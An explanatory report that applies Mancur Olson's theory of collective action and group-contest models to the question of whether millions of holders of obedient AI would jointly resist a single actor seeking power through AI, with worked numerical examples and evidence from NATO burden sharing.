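# Group size and free riding in resistance to a dominant AI actor

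## Why a million people may fail to defend an interest they share

Collective action is joint effort towards something that everyone involved wants. It is difficult when the result benefits people whether or not they contribute, because each member can then do better by leaving the effort to the others. Economists call this free riding. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson built a general theory of this problem. He concluded that small groups can often serve their common interests but large groups usually cannot, even when every member agrees on the aim and how to reach it.

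Olson wrote about trade associations, professional bodies and unions, but his theory also applies to resistance against a person, company or government that seeks control over everyone else by means of AI. This report calls such an actor the dominant actor, though some people prefer "AI hegemon". Suppose that millions of citizens and firms, the AI holders, can each use an obedient AI system, meaning one that reliably does what the person in charge of it asks. Nearly all the holders would want the dominant actor stopped, but an individual holder may still have no reason to help stop it.

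### The case for putting AI in many hands

OpenAI's founders believed that widely held AI protects against tyranny. When they announced the company in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether their freely available technology would also empower a villain. Altman replied, in an exchange reproduced in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), that most people are good, that their collective force contains the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. Musk wanted each AI to be, as far as possible, an extension of one individual's will. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) includes an account of the dinner conversation behind this position. The participants compared a few systems controlled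 by big corporations with a large number of independent ones, and chose the large number because the systems would check each other.

OpenAI's leaders still favour wide distribution. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that power over superintelligence will either be held by a handful of companies or be decentralised among people at large, and that he wants truly general AI in as many hands as possible. Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence) that is aligned with human intent and under human control. Both pieces argue for resilience and freedom in general. The 2015 interview explains more clearly how a large number of AI holders are supposed to stop a single one.

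*Extreme power concentration*, an overview of the risk by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes wide sharing of the best AI capabilities, where safe, among its remedies. It also argues that there is reason for optimism because almost everyone has an interest in preventing such concentration, including most of today's powerful people, who might lose out to their rivals.

Some arguments for dispersing AI among many holders could succeed even if those holders never resisted a tyrant. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, for example, Konwinski wants an open research commons with computing power on the scale of the leading laboratories, because science corrects its errors when many people can look for them.

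The argument from wide diffusion, as Altman made it in 2015, has three steps: almost everyone would lose if one actor came to rule; if everyone has AI, the many together have far more capability than that actor; therefore, they will stop the actor. Alexander disputed the second step because he thought it assumed that AI progresses slowly and stays easy to control, and he expected neither. But even if AI is obedient and no one has a runaway lead, the third step does not follow, because the members of a group may not act on what the group wants.

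Olson argued that even if all the members of a group are rational and self-interested and would gain from an objective, it does not follow that they will act to achieve it. 80,000 Hours recognizes that people might fail to coordinate, but attributes this mostly to limits on their understanding of events, such as secrecy, the speed of change, biased AI advisers and deliberate manipulation. The problem Olson described would remain even without these obstacles.

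Giving people obedient AI does not solve the free-rider problem. If a holder asks his AI whether to spend time or money resisting the dominant actor, it will answer accurately, and if he personally gains more by staying out, it will help him stay out. Musk wants to tie AI to individual will, but that will includes the individual's reluctance to spend time or money on others' behalf. An AI with its own commitment to defending the public might behave differently, but it would not be obedient.

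Altman's comparison with ordinary life also has a weakness. People do contain criminals and invaders by collective force, but largely through police, courts and armies funded by taxes. Olson emphasised that no major state in modern history has been able to support itself through voluntary contributions, even though its services are indispensable and patriotism is perhaps the strongest non-economic motive for loyalty to any organisation. The need for taxes is good evidence that voluntary contributions will not sustain a large and permanent effort, but weaker evidence about a short emergency, when people might give what they would never give every year.

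### Where the problem arises and where it does not

Free riding requires a collective good, which Olson defined as one that cannot feasibly be withheld from the other members of a group if any member consumes it. The same good can be collective for one group and private for another. A parade, for example, is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route but a private good for those who can see it only from a paid seat in the stands.

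Defence against a dominant actor can be a private good or a public one. A firm that secures its own servers benefits from its own spending, while a neighbour that spends nothing stays exposed, so self-interest is enough to explain why the firm buys protection. The argument from diffusion is strongest for this kind of defence. If dominance required breaking into a million separately guarded systems, a million selfish holders with good AI might be a formidable obstacle even if they never communicated.

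Some defences also protect people who did nothing to provide them. A firm that repairs a flaw in open-source software protects every user of that software, including its competitors. Several of the measures that 80,000 Hours recommends protect either everybody or nobody. These include audits that look for hidden loyalties in AI systems, rules that force laboratories to disclose what their models can do, and legal protection for whistleblowers. A citizen who campaigned for such a rule would be no safer afterwards than one who did not. These shared defences are the ones that matter if the AI actor targets a government or an army rather than private computers.

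### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson did not claim that collective goods never come about. He asked when a single self-interested member would buy one, knowing that the others would enjoy it free. Let *V* be the gain to the whole group, *C* the total cost of the good, and *F* the fraction of the group's gain that goes to one particular member. His own gain is then *F* × *V*. He comes out ahead by paying the entire bill if

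*F* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *F* > *C* / *V*.

A member pays for a good alone if his share of the group's gain exceeds the good's cost divided by that gain. For example, if a good costs a tenth of what it is worth to the group, a member who gets more than a tenth of the benefit has reason to provide it.

Even a group with a member willing to provide some of the good will tend to get less than it wants. A member acting independently increases the amount, *T*, until his fraction, *F*, of the group's additional gain equals the additional cost, *F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. The group would be best off if he continued until its whole additional gain equaled the additional cost, d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. Since *F* is less than one, he stops before reaching that amount.

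Suppose a million people each value escape from domination at $1,000, so the group would gain $1 billion. A campaign costing $100 million would secure their escape, and each dollar adds equally to the chance of success. If everyone gave $100, everyone would get something worth $1,000.

If one of them gives $100, a millionth of the budget, he raises the chance of success by one in a million. Success is worth $1 billion to the group, so that increase is worth $1,000 to them, ten times what he gave. But success is worth only $1,000 to him, so he gains a tenth of a cent on average. His own return, meaning what he personally gets back for each dollar he gives, is therefore a thousandth of a cent. This is true whatever he expects of the others, because until the budget is full, another $100 raises the chance of success by the same amount whether they have given nothing or nearly everything.

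Freedom is worth far more than $1,000, but even if each person values it at $1 million, a $100 gift brings the giver an expected benefit of only $1. He would break even only if he valued his own escape at $100 million, the cost of the whole campaign, which is Olson's condition again.

Altruism makes more of a difference. The gift creates $1,000 of benefit, nearly all of it for strangers, so a person who cared about a stranger's dollar a tenth as much as his own would be just about willing to give. Olson accepted that altruists might act in their group's interest, but he thought this possibility usually had no practical importance. The example cannot establish that, because it depends on how altruistic people actually are.

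### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by what a single member's contribution can do. In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains enough from the collective good to pay for it alone. If nine firms share the $1 billion stake equally, each has about $111 million to lose, so any one of them could fund the $100 million campaign and still come out ahead. Such a group will probably get the good, though Olson allowed that each member might hold back for a time, mistakenly believing that another would pay.

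In an *intermediate* group, no member would pay the whole cost alone, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes. If the same stake is divided among a hundred firms, each stands to lose $10 million, and none will spend $100 million to save it. But if one withholds its $1 million share, the chance of success drops by one percentage point and every other firm is $100,000 worse off in expectation. The others will notice and may stop paying too. Knowing this, the first firm may pay after all, or it may gamble that the others will keep paying. Olson called the outcome indeterminate and said only that such a group gets nothing without some coordination.

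The million people form a *latent* group, one so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. When one of them keeps his $100, each of the others loses only a tenth of a cent, so he has no reaction to fear. Olson called such groups "latent" because they have a power to act that ordinarily goes unused.

David Hume made a similar point two centuries earlier, in a passage that Olson quotes. Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows the project will fail if he does not do his part. A thousand people cannot, because so complicated a plan is hard to coordinate and each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the others.

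Olson gave three reasons why larger groups are less likely to further their common interest, and their effects add up. Two concern the members' gains. In a larger group, each member gets a smaller fraction of the gain, and so less reward for anything he does for the group. It is also less likely that any member, or any small subset of members, gains enough to cover the cost. Eleven of the hundred firms could fund the whole campaign and still profit, whereas it would take more than 100,000 of the million people to do the same.

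The remaining reason is the cost of organising, which includes finding members, agreeing on a plan and checking who did their part, on top of the contributions themselves. The total rises with the size of the group, although the cost per person may fall because large organisations have economies of scale. Much of it must also be paid before the group has obtained anything. In the example, the group's gains leave ample money for organising, since each person would still be $900 better off after giving $100. But whoever pays to print the first leaflet bears the whole expense while a million people share the benefit, so they have as little reason to pay for it as they have to contribute.

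Olson argued that in a large, or "latent", group, one person's failure to contribute places no noticeable burden on anyone else and so does not lead others to stop contributing. This was his answer to the natural objection that a sensible person will contribute because, if he does not, others will not either. The objection may be right for a small group. But a member of a latent group is in the same position as a firm in a competitive market, which does not limit its output for fear that rivals will also produce more and drive down the price.

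The other reply is a conditional pledge, in which everyone promises to contribute but the promises lapse unless nearly everyone signs. Olson thought this was no better. If the scheme can proceed with a few signatures missing, each person hopes to be one of those who don't sign. If it needs every signature, each person can hold out for a bribe. His argument, made in a footnote, is rather hasty, because a pledge could use many rules between those two. Resistance to a dominant actor at least does not need unanimity, because a person who sits out takes nothing away from those who join. In a cartel, by contrast, one outsider can sell more at the higher price and take the gains for himself, which can make the cartel collapse.

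Olson's own evidence for the advantage of small groups is only suggestive. In a large bank studied by the sociologist John James, subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, while other subgroups had 14. But the bank presumably chose those sizes for its own reasons, and even a group of 14 is far smaller than a million people. Shareholders in large companies are a closer parallel. Thousands of them have the legal power to dismiss bad managers and a common interest in doing so, yet the typical shareholder does nothing because nearly all the gain from any improvement would go to the others.

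### The opponent keeps what he wins

Olson noted that a shareholder who wants the manager's job and its spoils for himself is an exception, because he is not working for a collective good. According to Olson, most attempts to overthrow a management come from such shareholders.

Suppose a dominant actor has $1 billion at stake, and the million people opposing him have $1,000 each, for the same total. Suppose also that $100 of the people's spending raises their chance of success by one in a million, and $100 of his lowers it by the same amount. Either side's $100 is then worth $1,000 to that side as a whole. The dominant actor collects all of that $1,000, but a person who spends $100 opposing him collects only a tenth of a cent. He therefore has a strong reason to spend and each of them has almost none, even though the two sides have equal stakes and their money is equally effective. A formal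 model of the contest would be needed to show how far this holds when both sides adjust their efforts to each other.

The example overstates his strength by treating him as a single actor with one budget and one set of aims, when would-be rulers have normally depended on other people.

### How large groups act all the same

Large groups do sometimes act, which Olson explained by the *selective incentive*, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributed. The collective good itself gives no one a reason to contribute, because everyone receives it either way. The selective incentive has to be worth more to the member than his share of the cost. A $120 fine for non-payers would bring in the million contributions of $100, but a $50 fine would not.

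Rewards work on the same principle but need a source of money. Suppose a service costs an association $100 to supply and is worth $250 to each member. The association can charge $200, leaving the buyer $50 better off, and put $100 towards the campaign. If a rival offers the same service at cost, the scheme fails, which is why Olson thought such an association usually needs some advantage over its competitors.

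The difficulty with fines and rewards is that whoever sets them up serves the whole group at their own expense. Olson argued that large lobbies are by-products of organisations people first build for some other purpose, one that gives the organisation the power to compel or something to sell. In his account, doctors joined the American Medical Association largely for individual benefits, above all help in defending malpractice suits, and their membership then supported a powerful lobby. Labour unions, with their compulsory membership, were his largest case. If he was right, effective resistance to a dominant actor should come less from new movements of AI holders than from organisations that can already compel or reward their members, above all the state, which can tax.

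### What AI could change

The argument so far does not depend on AI, but technology could affect it by changing how hard it is to organise, how much of a burden it is for each person to contribute, how many helpers a dominant actor needs, and how hard it is to reward or punish individuals.

The most natural hope for AI holders is that AI will lower the cost of organising. If each had an AI delegate, meaning an AI system that decides and acts on behalf of one person or firm, the delegates might find allies, negotiate shares and verify payments among a million people for very little money. That would weaken the third of Olson's reasons but not the first two. Delegates might also make contributions visible, which matters because Olson's distinction between intermediate and latent groups depended partly on what members can find out about each other. However, he knew of no group that had done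 much to make individual efforts more noticeable, apart from improving information. Even if members can see who did not pay, they may not lose enough from it to care.

Cheaper effort would reduce *C*, the cost of the defence. Olson conceded that if a good became so cheap that any one member would gladly buy it, a group of any size could have a little of it, though he considered the case empirically trivial. In the example, the cost would have to fall from $100 million to under $1,000. AI that lowers the defenders' costs will also lower their opponent's. Much then depends on cost elasticity, written α, which is the percentage by which a person's cost rises when their effort rises by one per cent. If costs rise steeply with effort, the same total effort costs far less when a million people share it than when one person makes it alone.

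The third change would favour the dominant actor. Soldiers, officials and employees can refuse to cooperate, so a ruler who needs thousands of them has his own collective action problem. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and expects AI workforces to make large human teams less necessary, possibly so much that a small group could seize a government without any other human help. Strikes and uprisings would also lose force once people had no valuable labour to withhold. 80,000 Hours hedges these forecasts considerably. To the extent that they come true, treating the dominant actor as a single decision-maker with a single budget would no longer be a simplification.

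Rewarding contributors and penalizing free riders has always required work to find out who did what. AI could sharply reduce that work, and an association of AI holders might then offer a discount or service only to those who contribute. A dominant actor could use similar records to punish each person who joined the resistance, and he needs no one else's contribution to set up the system.

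## A model of one actor against a million

Olson asked whether a group will buy a good at a given cost. But the effort needed to stop a dominant actor depends on how hard he fights. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), the economists Esteban and Ray modelled contests of this kind between groups. They showed that a large group can be more likely to win even though its members free ride, provided that each person's burden rises fast enough as he does more.

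### How the contest works

Several groups want different outcomes, and only one can get its way. Each member decides how much effort to contribute, in money or hours, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one side puts in 30 units and the other 10, the first has a 75% chance. Only the winning group receives the prize, and nobody gets their effort back.

Some prizes benefit every member of a group in full, whatever the group's size. Esteban and Ray's examples include abortion rights and a shorter working day. Members have to divide other prizes, such as an extra $1 billion for Medicare, so each gets less as the group grows. Freedom from a dominant actor is mostly a prize of the first kind, since one person's freedom does not use up anyone else's.

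As Olson argued, a member of a large group does less than he would in a small one. The group may still do more in total because it has more members, depending on how each person's costs rise with effort. Suppose that *a* units of effort cost a person *a*²/2 dollars. Someone who does 100 units alone pays $5,000, and the last unit costs him about $100. A hundred people who do one unit each pay 50 cents apiece, or $50 altogether. The larger group pays less because each person's first unit costs the least. If every unit cost the same, it would lose this advantage, since 100 units would cost the same however many people shared them.

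To find how much a member will do, let *p* be his group's share of the effort and *A* the total effort on all sides. One more unit from him raises the group's chance of winning by (1 − *p*)/*A*. If winning is worth *w* to him personally, that unit brings him (1 − *p*) × *w*/*A*. Let the cost of his effort *a* be *a*^α/α, where α is the cost elasticity. One more unit then costs him *a*^(α−1), and he stops where gain and cost are equal:

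(1 − *p*) × *w* / *A* = *a*^(α−1).

This is the first-order condition. Free riding enters through *w*, which leaves out what the other members gain.

With two groups, each group's chance of losing is the other's chance of winning. Dividing group 2's condition by group 1's therefore gives

(*A*₁/*A*₂) × (*w*₂/*w*₁) = (*a*₂/*a*₁)^(α−1).

Each member's effort is his group's total divided by its number of members, *n*. Substituting this and rearranging gives the odds of group 2 against group 1:

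*A*₂/*A*₁ = [(*w*₂/*w*₁) × (*n*₂/*n*₁)^(α−1)]^(1/α).

Esteban and Ray use α for the elasticity of marginal cost, which is one less than the α in this report, so their critical value of 1 corresponds to 2 here. They also assume that marginal cost approaches zero as effort does. This excludes our α = 1, which is best understood as the limiting case for the odds as α falls toward 1.

### A billion dollars on each side

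Suppose again that one actor with $1 billion at stake faces a million people with $1,000 each. Each person has a millionth as much at stake as the actor, but the people outnumber it a million to one. Which difference matters more depends on α.

*Groups in conflict* (Mayoral and Ray, 2022) uses the same cost function but lets a leader set every member's effort to maximise the average member's payoff. The odds are then (*n*₂/*n*₁) × (*w*₂/*w*₁)^(1/α). Comparing these odds with the earlier result shows how much of that result comes from free riding.

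| Cost elasticity α | People's odds if each chooses his own effort | People's odds if a leader sets everyone's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 | even |
| 1.5 | 1 to 100 | 100 to 1 |
| 2 | even | 1,000 to 1 |
| 3 | 100 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |

Free riding divides the people's odds by a million at α = 1 and still by a hundred at α = 3. When the burden of effort rises more steeply, as it does at higher α, free riding isn't eliminated, but a lone opponent is at such a disadvantage that the people can tolerate a good deal of it.

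Esteban and Ray quote the economist Vilfredo Pareto on a smaller version of the same contest, in which a measure would take one franc from each of a thousand people and give the thousand francs to one man. Pareto expected the man to succeed. In the model, the man is the favourite only if α is below 2.

Valuing each person's freedom at $1,000 makes the two sides' total stakes equal, which is arithmetically the same as a $1 billion prize that the winners must divide. This is the hardest case for a large group. If each person valued his freedom at $1 million, the people's odds would be 1 to 1,000 at α = 1, even at α = 1.5 and about 32 to 1 at α = 2. If each valued it as highly as the dominant actor values power, the sides would be even at α = 1 and the people would be ahead at any higher α.

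Esteban and Ray proved the general version. When α is above 2, larger groups are more likely to win whatever the prize. When α is between 1 and 2, they are more likely to win if enough of the prize is something every member enjoys in full. At α = 1.5, for example, it is enough for this part to make up half of what winning is worth to a member of the smaller group. The same conditions apply when comparing groups within a single contest and when one group grows while the others adjust. But when members must divide the whole prize, those in larger groups end up with less on average, even if their side wins more often.

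Esteban and Ray cite the maxim "divide and conquer" as informal support. If smaller groups were always more potent, a ruler who split his opponents into smaller groups would make them more dangerous.

Mayoral and Ray have better evidence on a slightly different question. They studied which ethnic groups took part in armed conflict between 1960 and 2006 and found no significant overall relationship with group size. But more oil in a group's homeland was associated with relatively more conflict involving small groups, and a lack of political and civil rights in the country with relatively more involving large ones. This fits the theory, because oil revenue has to be divided and rights do not. It is mildly encouraging for resistance to a dominant actor, where the prize is closer to rights than to oil. However, the data cover who fights rather than who wins. They also don't test whether rising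 costs overcome free riding, because leaders set everyone's effort in Mayoral and Ray's theory.

### What AI could do to the odds

Esteban and Ray did not write about AI. What follows are calculations from their model, together with assumptions about what AI will cost.

If AI lowers the cost of effort by the same proportion for both sides, the odds do not change. Multiplying everyone's cost by a constant puts the same factor in both first-order conditions, and it cancels when one condition is divided by the other. Both sides do more work, spend as much as before and have the same chance of winning. Giving everyone the same productivity gain is therefore no defence in itself. An unequal gain does change the odds. If the dominant actor's AI did the same work at a hundredth of the people's cost, the people's odds at α = 2 would fall from even to 1 to 10.

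AI could also change α. Esteban and Ray explain that each further hour is harder for a person to give up, because there are only 24 hours in the day. This need not be true of money, since someone who can borrow freely pays the same interest on each further dollar. They expect narrow groups to be more common where rich people contribute money, and broad groups where poorer people contribute time.

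A man who wants to sway public opinion on his own soon runs out of hours, and if he hires people he has to find, manage and trust them. If he can instead rent AI agents, and the thousandth costs no more than the first, his α falls towards 1. At α = 1.1, the people's odds are about 1 to 81,000. They lose their advantage even though every one of them can rent the same agents at the same price, because that advantage came from the difficulty one person had in doing the work of a million.

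A shortage of computing power would raise α again if it affected large users more than small ones. That could happen if a dominant actor's own purchases drove up the price of chips, or if suppliers limited how much each customer could buy. A shortage that raised the price equally for everyone would increase costs proportionally and leave the odds unchanged. Some kinds of effort may also still have to come from people. Nobody can rent extra votes or hire extra people to strike from his own job, so α should stay higher in contests that depend on votes or strikes.

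### When taking part costs a cent

At α = 2 the people have even odds. By the first-order condition, each spends about an eightieth of a cent, or $125 across the whole million, while the dominant actor spends $125 million. They can match him only because the first bit of each person's effort costs almost nothing.

In reality, a person has to hear about a campaign, decide whether to trust it and work out how to help before contributing anything. If this costs each person one cent, then by the same calculation only about 2,000 of the million still gain by joining, and the odds fall from even to about 1 to 22. At ten cents, about two dozen people join and the odds are roughly 1 to 200.

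Higher stakes restore much of the large group's advantage. If freedom is worth $1 million to each person and taking part costs a dollar, about 53,000 join at α = 2, and they are still 7 to 1 favourites. The advantage can therefore survive a small cost of entry, but only with both steep costs and high personal stakes.

Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, found the problem in a more general setting, a version of Esteban and Ray's model with small fixed costs of participation. Large groups again fail to provide a collective good if each member's benefit shrinks enough as the group grows. Conlon and Pecorino (2022), in *Public good provision with participation costs*, showed that this failure extends to goods with only slight dilution, which the 2008 paper had considered exempt. If the benefit per person from a fixed total contribution eventually falls to zero,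 members of a sufficiently large group will not take part. This result does not cover freedom that everyone enjoys in full. But in a contest, one person's effect on the outcome shrinks as his side grows, so even then a fixed cost is a bigger obstacle for a larger group.

AI may help the people most by reducing these costs. An AI delegate that read the appeals and made the payments could save its owner nearly all the trouble of taking part. In the $1,000 example, however, the whole million would join only if each delegate could do this for less than about an eightieth of a cent.

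### Equal members and efforts that add up

Esteban and Ray assume that every member of a group has the same stake. If stakes differ, the first-order condition implies that someone with twice as much to lose makes twice as much effort at α = 2, four times as much at α = 1.5 and about a thousand times as much at α = 1.1. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, found an extreme case in a contest between two groups, where only the member of each group who values the prize most makes any effort if nobody sabotages their own side. If AI brings α close to 1, resistance will depend on the few AI holders with the most to lose, and the number of others will hardly matter.

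Adding up efforts may understate what people achieve together. A million people marching on the same day may accomplish more than the same people marching separately, because a demonstration impresses partly by its size. Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, model two groups whose members' efforts can reinforce each other. When efforts simply add, the odds match those above. If every member enjoys the full prize, any reinforcement makes the larger group the favourite, even at α = 1. If the group must divide the prize, the reinforcement has to be strong. In the billion-dollar example, the people would reach even odds at α = 1 only if a million people doing one unit each had a million times the effect of their summed efforts, which is hard to believe of any protest.

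Other efforts achieve nothing until enough people join. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2023) models a group that succeeds only if a minimum number of members take part. Each member knows how burdensome taking part would be for him, but not for the others. Very large groups are sure to succeed if the minimum grows more slowly than the two-thirds power of the group's size, meaning that a group eight times as large needs fewer than four times as many participants. If the minimum grows faster, as it does for a campaign that needs a fixed percentage of the population, an unorganised group above a certain size has no chance.

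A simple organisation helps by asking who is willing, calling the plan off if too few people volunteer, and otherwise picking exactly as many volunteers as it needs. The chance of success still falls towards zero as the group grows, but so slowly that it can be significant in groups of tens of thousands.

The rule that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort is also open to question. Under that rule neither side ever gives up completely, because even the smallest effort wins against an opponent who does nothing. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) considers a rule under which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, and one side may then submit. The odds in the table leave out that possibility, which is a serious omission when the subject is domination.

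### Waiting for others, and fearing punishment

In Esteban and Ray's model, everyone chooses at the same moment. Real people can wait to see what others do, and this makes the outcome more extreme. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) finds that a large group whose members can wait succeeds either immediately or never.

Repeated interaction only partly curbs free riding. Pecorino and Temimi's *Public good provision in a repeated game* (2007) found that small participation costs break down cooperation in large groups that lobby repeatedly for tariffs, though cooperation can survive where members value the good directly.

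A larger omission is that the dominant actor in the model can outspend his opponents but cannot hurt them. In *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, Jehiel and Leduc (2026) model activists who decide one after another whether to join a protest, while a government waits for the right moment to use force. The government can use force only once and can punish only a limited number of people, chosen at random from those who have joined, so each person's risk falls as the crowd grows. If the police can arrest 1,000 people, the chance of arrest is one in two in a crowd of 2,000 and one in a thousand in a crowd of a million.

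Reaching that size is difficult because joining is worthwhile only if enough others join too. If the number required is larger than the crowd size at which people stop fearing arrest, nobody joins, because everyone expects the crackdown to come first. A million people may therefore never assemble, even though they would be safe together.

Governments can also miscalculate. When protesters cannot see how many have joined, a government may delay a crackdown to keep them from finding out, and the movement may meanwhile grow too large to stop. The same can happen to a government that reacts slowly, even if it can punish many people. But if it can commit to punishing particular individuals, for instance by using time-stamped social media posts, it can react much more slowly and still deter them. AI that identified each participant within hours would let a dominant actor respond quickly and target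 individuals precisely, so their numbers would protect a million people much less.

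## When a few large members pay for everyone

The million people in the $1 billion example each have the same $1,000 at stake. Real AI holders are far less equal, ranging from a student with a chatbot subscription to a company that owns the data centres the chatbot runs on. Olson thought inequality could help a group, because a member with enough to lose will pay for a collective good even if no one else does. Economists have tested this idea since the 1960s on NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, in which a few large countries and many small ones share an enemy.

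### Why the largest ally pays more than its share

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated deterrence as a collective good. Once an alliance can defend Germany and France, for instance, defending Belgium as well costs almost nothing. Each government considers what the others spend and raises its own defence budget until another dollar would bring its country less than a dollar of benefit.

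They pictured two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for defence. Suppose that alone, Big Atlantis would buy 100 units and Little Atlantis 20. In the alliance, Little Atlantis gets 100 units free, more than it would have bought, so it buys none. Big Atlantis could cut its forces in protest, but Little Atlantis would not start paying until they fell below 20 units.

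In practice, Little Atlantis may spend some of the money it saves through free protection on defence, but Big Atlantis will still bear a disproportionate share of the burden. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the people and twice the income, and buys twice as much defence. Both countries benefit from the same total, but another unit protects twice as many people in Big Atlantis and is worth twice as much there. Since both pay the same price per unit, either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less. The alliance also ends up with too little defence, as in Olson's general theory.

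Olson and Zeckhauser made an exception for all-out war, when a country may put everything it saves back into defence. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American strength grew.

To test the theory, they ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product (GNP) in 1964 and by the percentage of GNP each spent on defence. The United States, the largest economy, spent 9.0%, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. The rank correlation was 0.490, on a scale where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. A correlation this high would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635, and differences in income per head did not explain the pattern.

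With only 14 countries, though, a single one can change the correlation a lot. Leaving out the United States lowers the 1964 correlation to about 0.36, which could easily be chance, while leaving out Portugal raises it to about 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7% of its GNP on defence, more than any ally except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO's common purpose.

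Olson and Zeckhauser had better evidence from NATO's shared depots and pipelines, where each member paid an agreed percentage of the cost of every project. A country with a 5% share gets $20 worth of pipeline for each dollar it pays, so it has much more reason to support new projects than to buy tanks on its own. As they predicted, the small allies did not lag in this spending. Larger countries tended to spend a smaller percentage of their income on these projects, with a rank correlation of −0.538. But the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, many of them small. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from sharing the cost and how much from getting the facilities.

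### What each ally gets for itself

Portugal's war points to a weakness in the theory, which overlooks that armed forces do several jobs at once. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) distinguishes between these jobs. A nuclear arsenal can deter an attack on every ally. Troops on a border mainly protect the countries behind it, and moving them to one stretch leaves another exposed. British operations against terrorism in Northern Ireland mostly benefited Britain. The more a country's security depends on forces that protect a border or serve mostly its own needs, the less it can leave to a larger ally.

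In 1967 NATO replaced its threat of immediate nuclear retaliation with a doctrine of measured responses, which also relied on conventional forces. An ally that neglected its own army might now invite an attack. Sandler and Murdoch found no significant relationship between an ally's income and its defence burden from 1990 to 1999. They expected large allies to carry disproportionate burdens again as NATO expanded and its strategy changed, and this happened after 2002.

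Allies may free ride even when their burdens are proportionate. In *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024) tested for free riding by examining how 27 allies responded to one another's budgets. They estimated that if all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, the remaining ally cuts its own by a cumulative 0.21% to 0.31% over 15 years. For example, if the others spend $1 trillion and the remaining ally spends $10 billion, the others add $10 billion and the remaining ally cuts $21 million to $31 million, which offsets very little of the increase.

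The latest figures only partly fit Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. According to NATO (2026), members promised at a 2025 summit in The Hague to spend 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence by 2035, with 3.5% for core military needs and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026) gives the alliance's estimates of core spending for 2026, some of which appear below beside the 1964 figures. The definitions have changed a little, so the order of the countries matters more than the exact percentages.

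| Country | 1964, % of GNP | 2026 estimate, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0 | 3.17 |
| Germany | 5.5 | 2.69 |
| United Kingdom | 7.0 | 2.56 |
| France | 6.7 | 2.22 |
| Portugal | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| Greece | 4.2 | 3.65 |
| Poland | not a member | 4.68 |
| Latvia | not a member | 4.92 |
| Estonia | not a member | 5.1 |
| Lithuania | not a member | 5.33 |

In 2025 the United States still paid a disproportionate share, contributing 60% of the allies' defence spending with 52% of their combined GDP, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. But the Baltic states, among the smallest members, now spend the most relative to their economies. Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for this possibility, because a member's stake depends on its exposure as well as its size, and a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a distant one.

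The European allies and Canada are also catching up. Their share of NATO's spending has risen from 30.3% in 2021 to an expected 42.7% in 2026, according to *Defence Spending* (2026), a summary by the Estonian research institute ICDS. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and American pressure both occurred in this period, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could achieve much by pressure, because it would harm itself by carrying out a threat to withdraw its protection. That argument is weaker if the smaller allies believe it might withdraw anyway.

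### How a larger group can find its payers more easily

NATO has 32 members, a few of them very large, while the AI holders number in the millions. Olson thought that adding members made a group less likely to act. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, objected that this depends on how the cost of the good changes with the number of people who enjoy it. If the cost rises in proportion to that number, Olson was right. But many collective goods cost about the same however many people benefit. A campaign for a law, for example, doesn't cost more because the law will protect more people.

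In the earlier example, each of the nine firms has about $111 million at stake, so any of them would pay for a $100 million campaign. If a million people with $1,000 each at stake join the group, its total gain, *V*, doubles to $2 billion, while each firm's fraction of it, *F*, falls from a ninth to an eighteenth. *F* × *V* is still about $111 million, so each firm has as much reason to pay as before, even though the newcomers ride free.

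Enlarging a group also makes it more likely to include someone who will pay. Oliver and Marwell supposed that one person in a hundred has both enough interest in a good and enough money to buy it for everyone. If people join groups at random, the chance that a group of *n* contains at least one such person is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

If each member independently has a 1% chance of being willing to pay for a shared defence, the chance that a group includes at least one willing member is about 10% for a group of ten, 63% for a hundred and almost 100% for a thousand. Even if only one AI holder in 100,000 would pay, a million holders would include about ten who would.

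When no one will pay the whole cost alone, a larger group may need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell imagined computer users buying a $125 program to which the average user would give $5. If everyone gave $5, it would take 25 people. If some would give much more than others, it might take 15 contributors in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more of the rare people who would give a lot.

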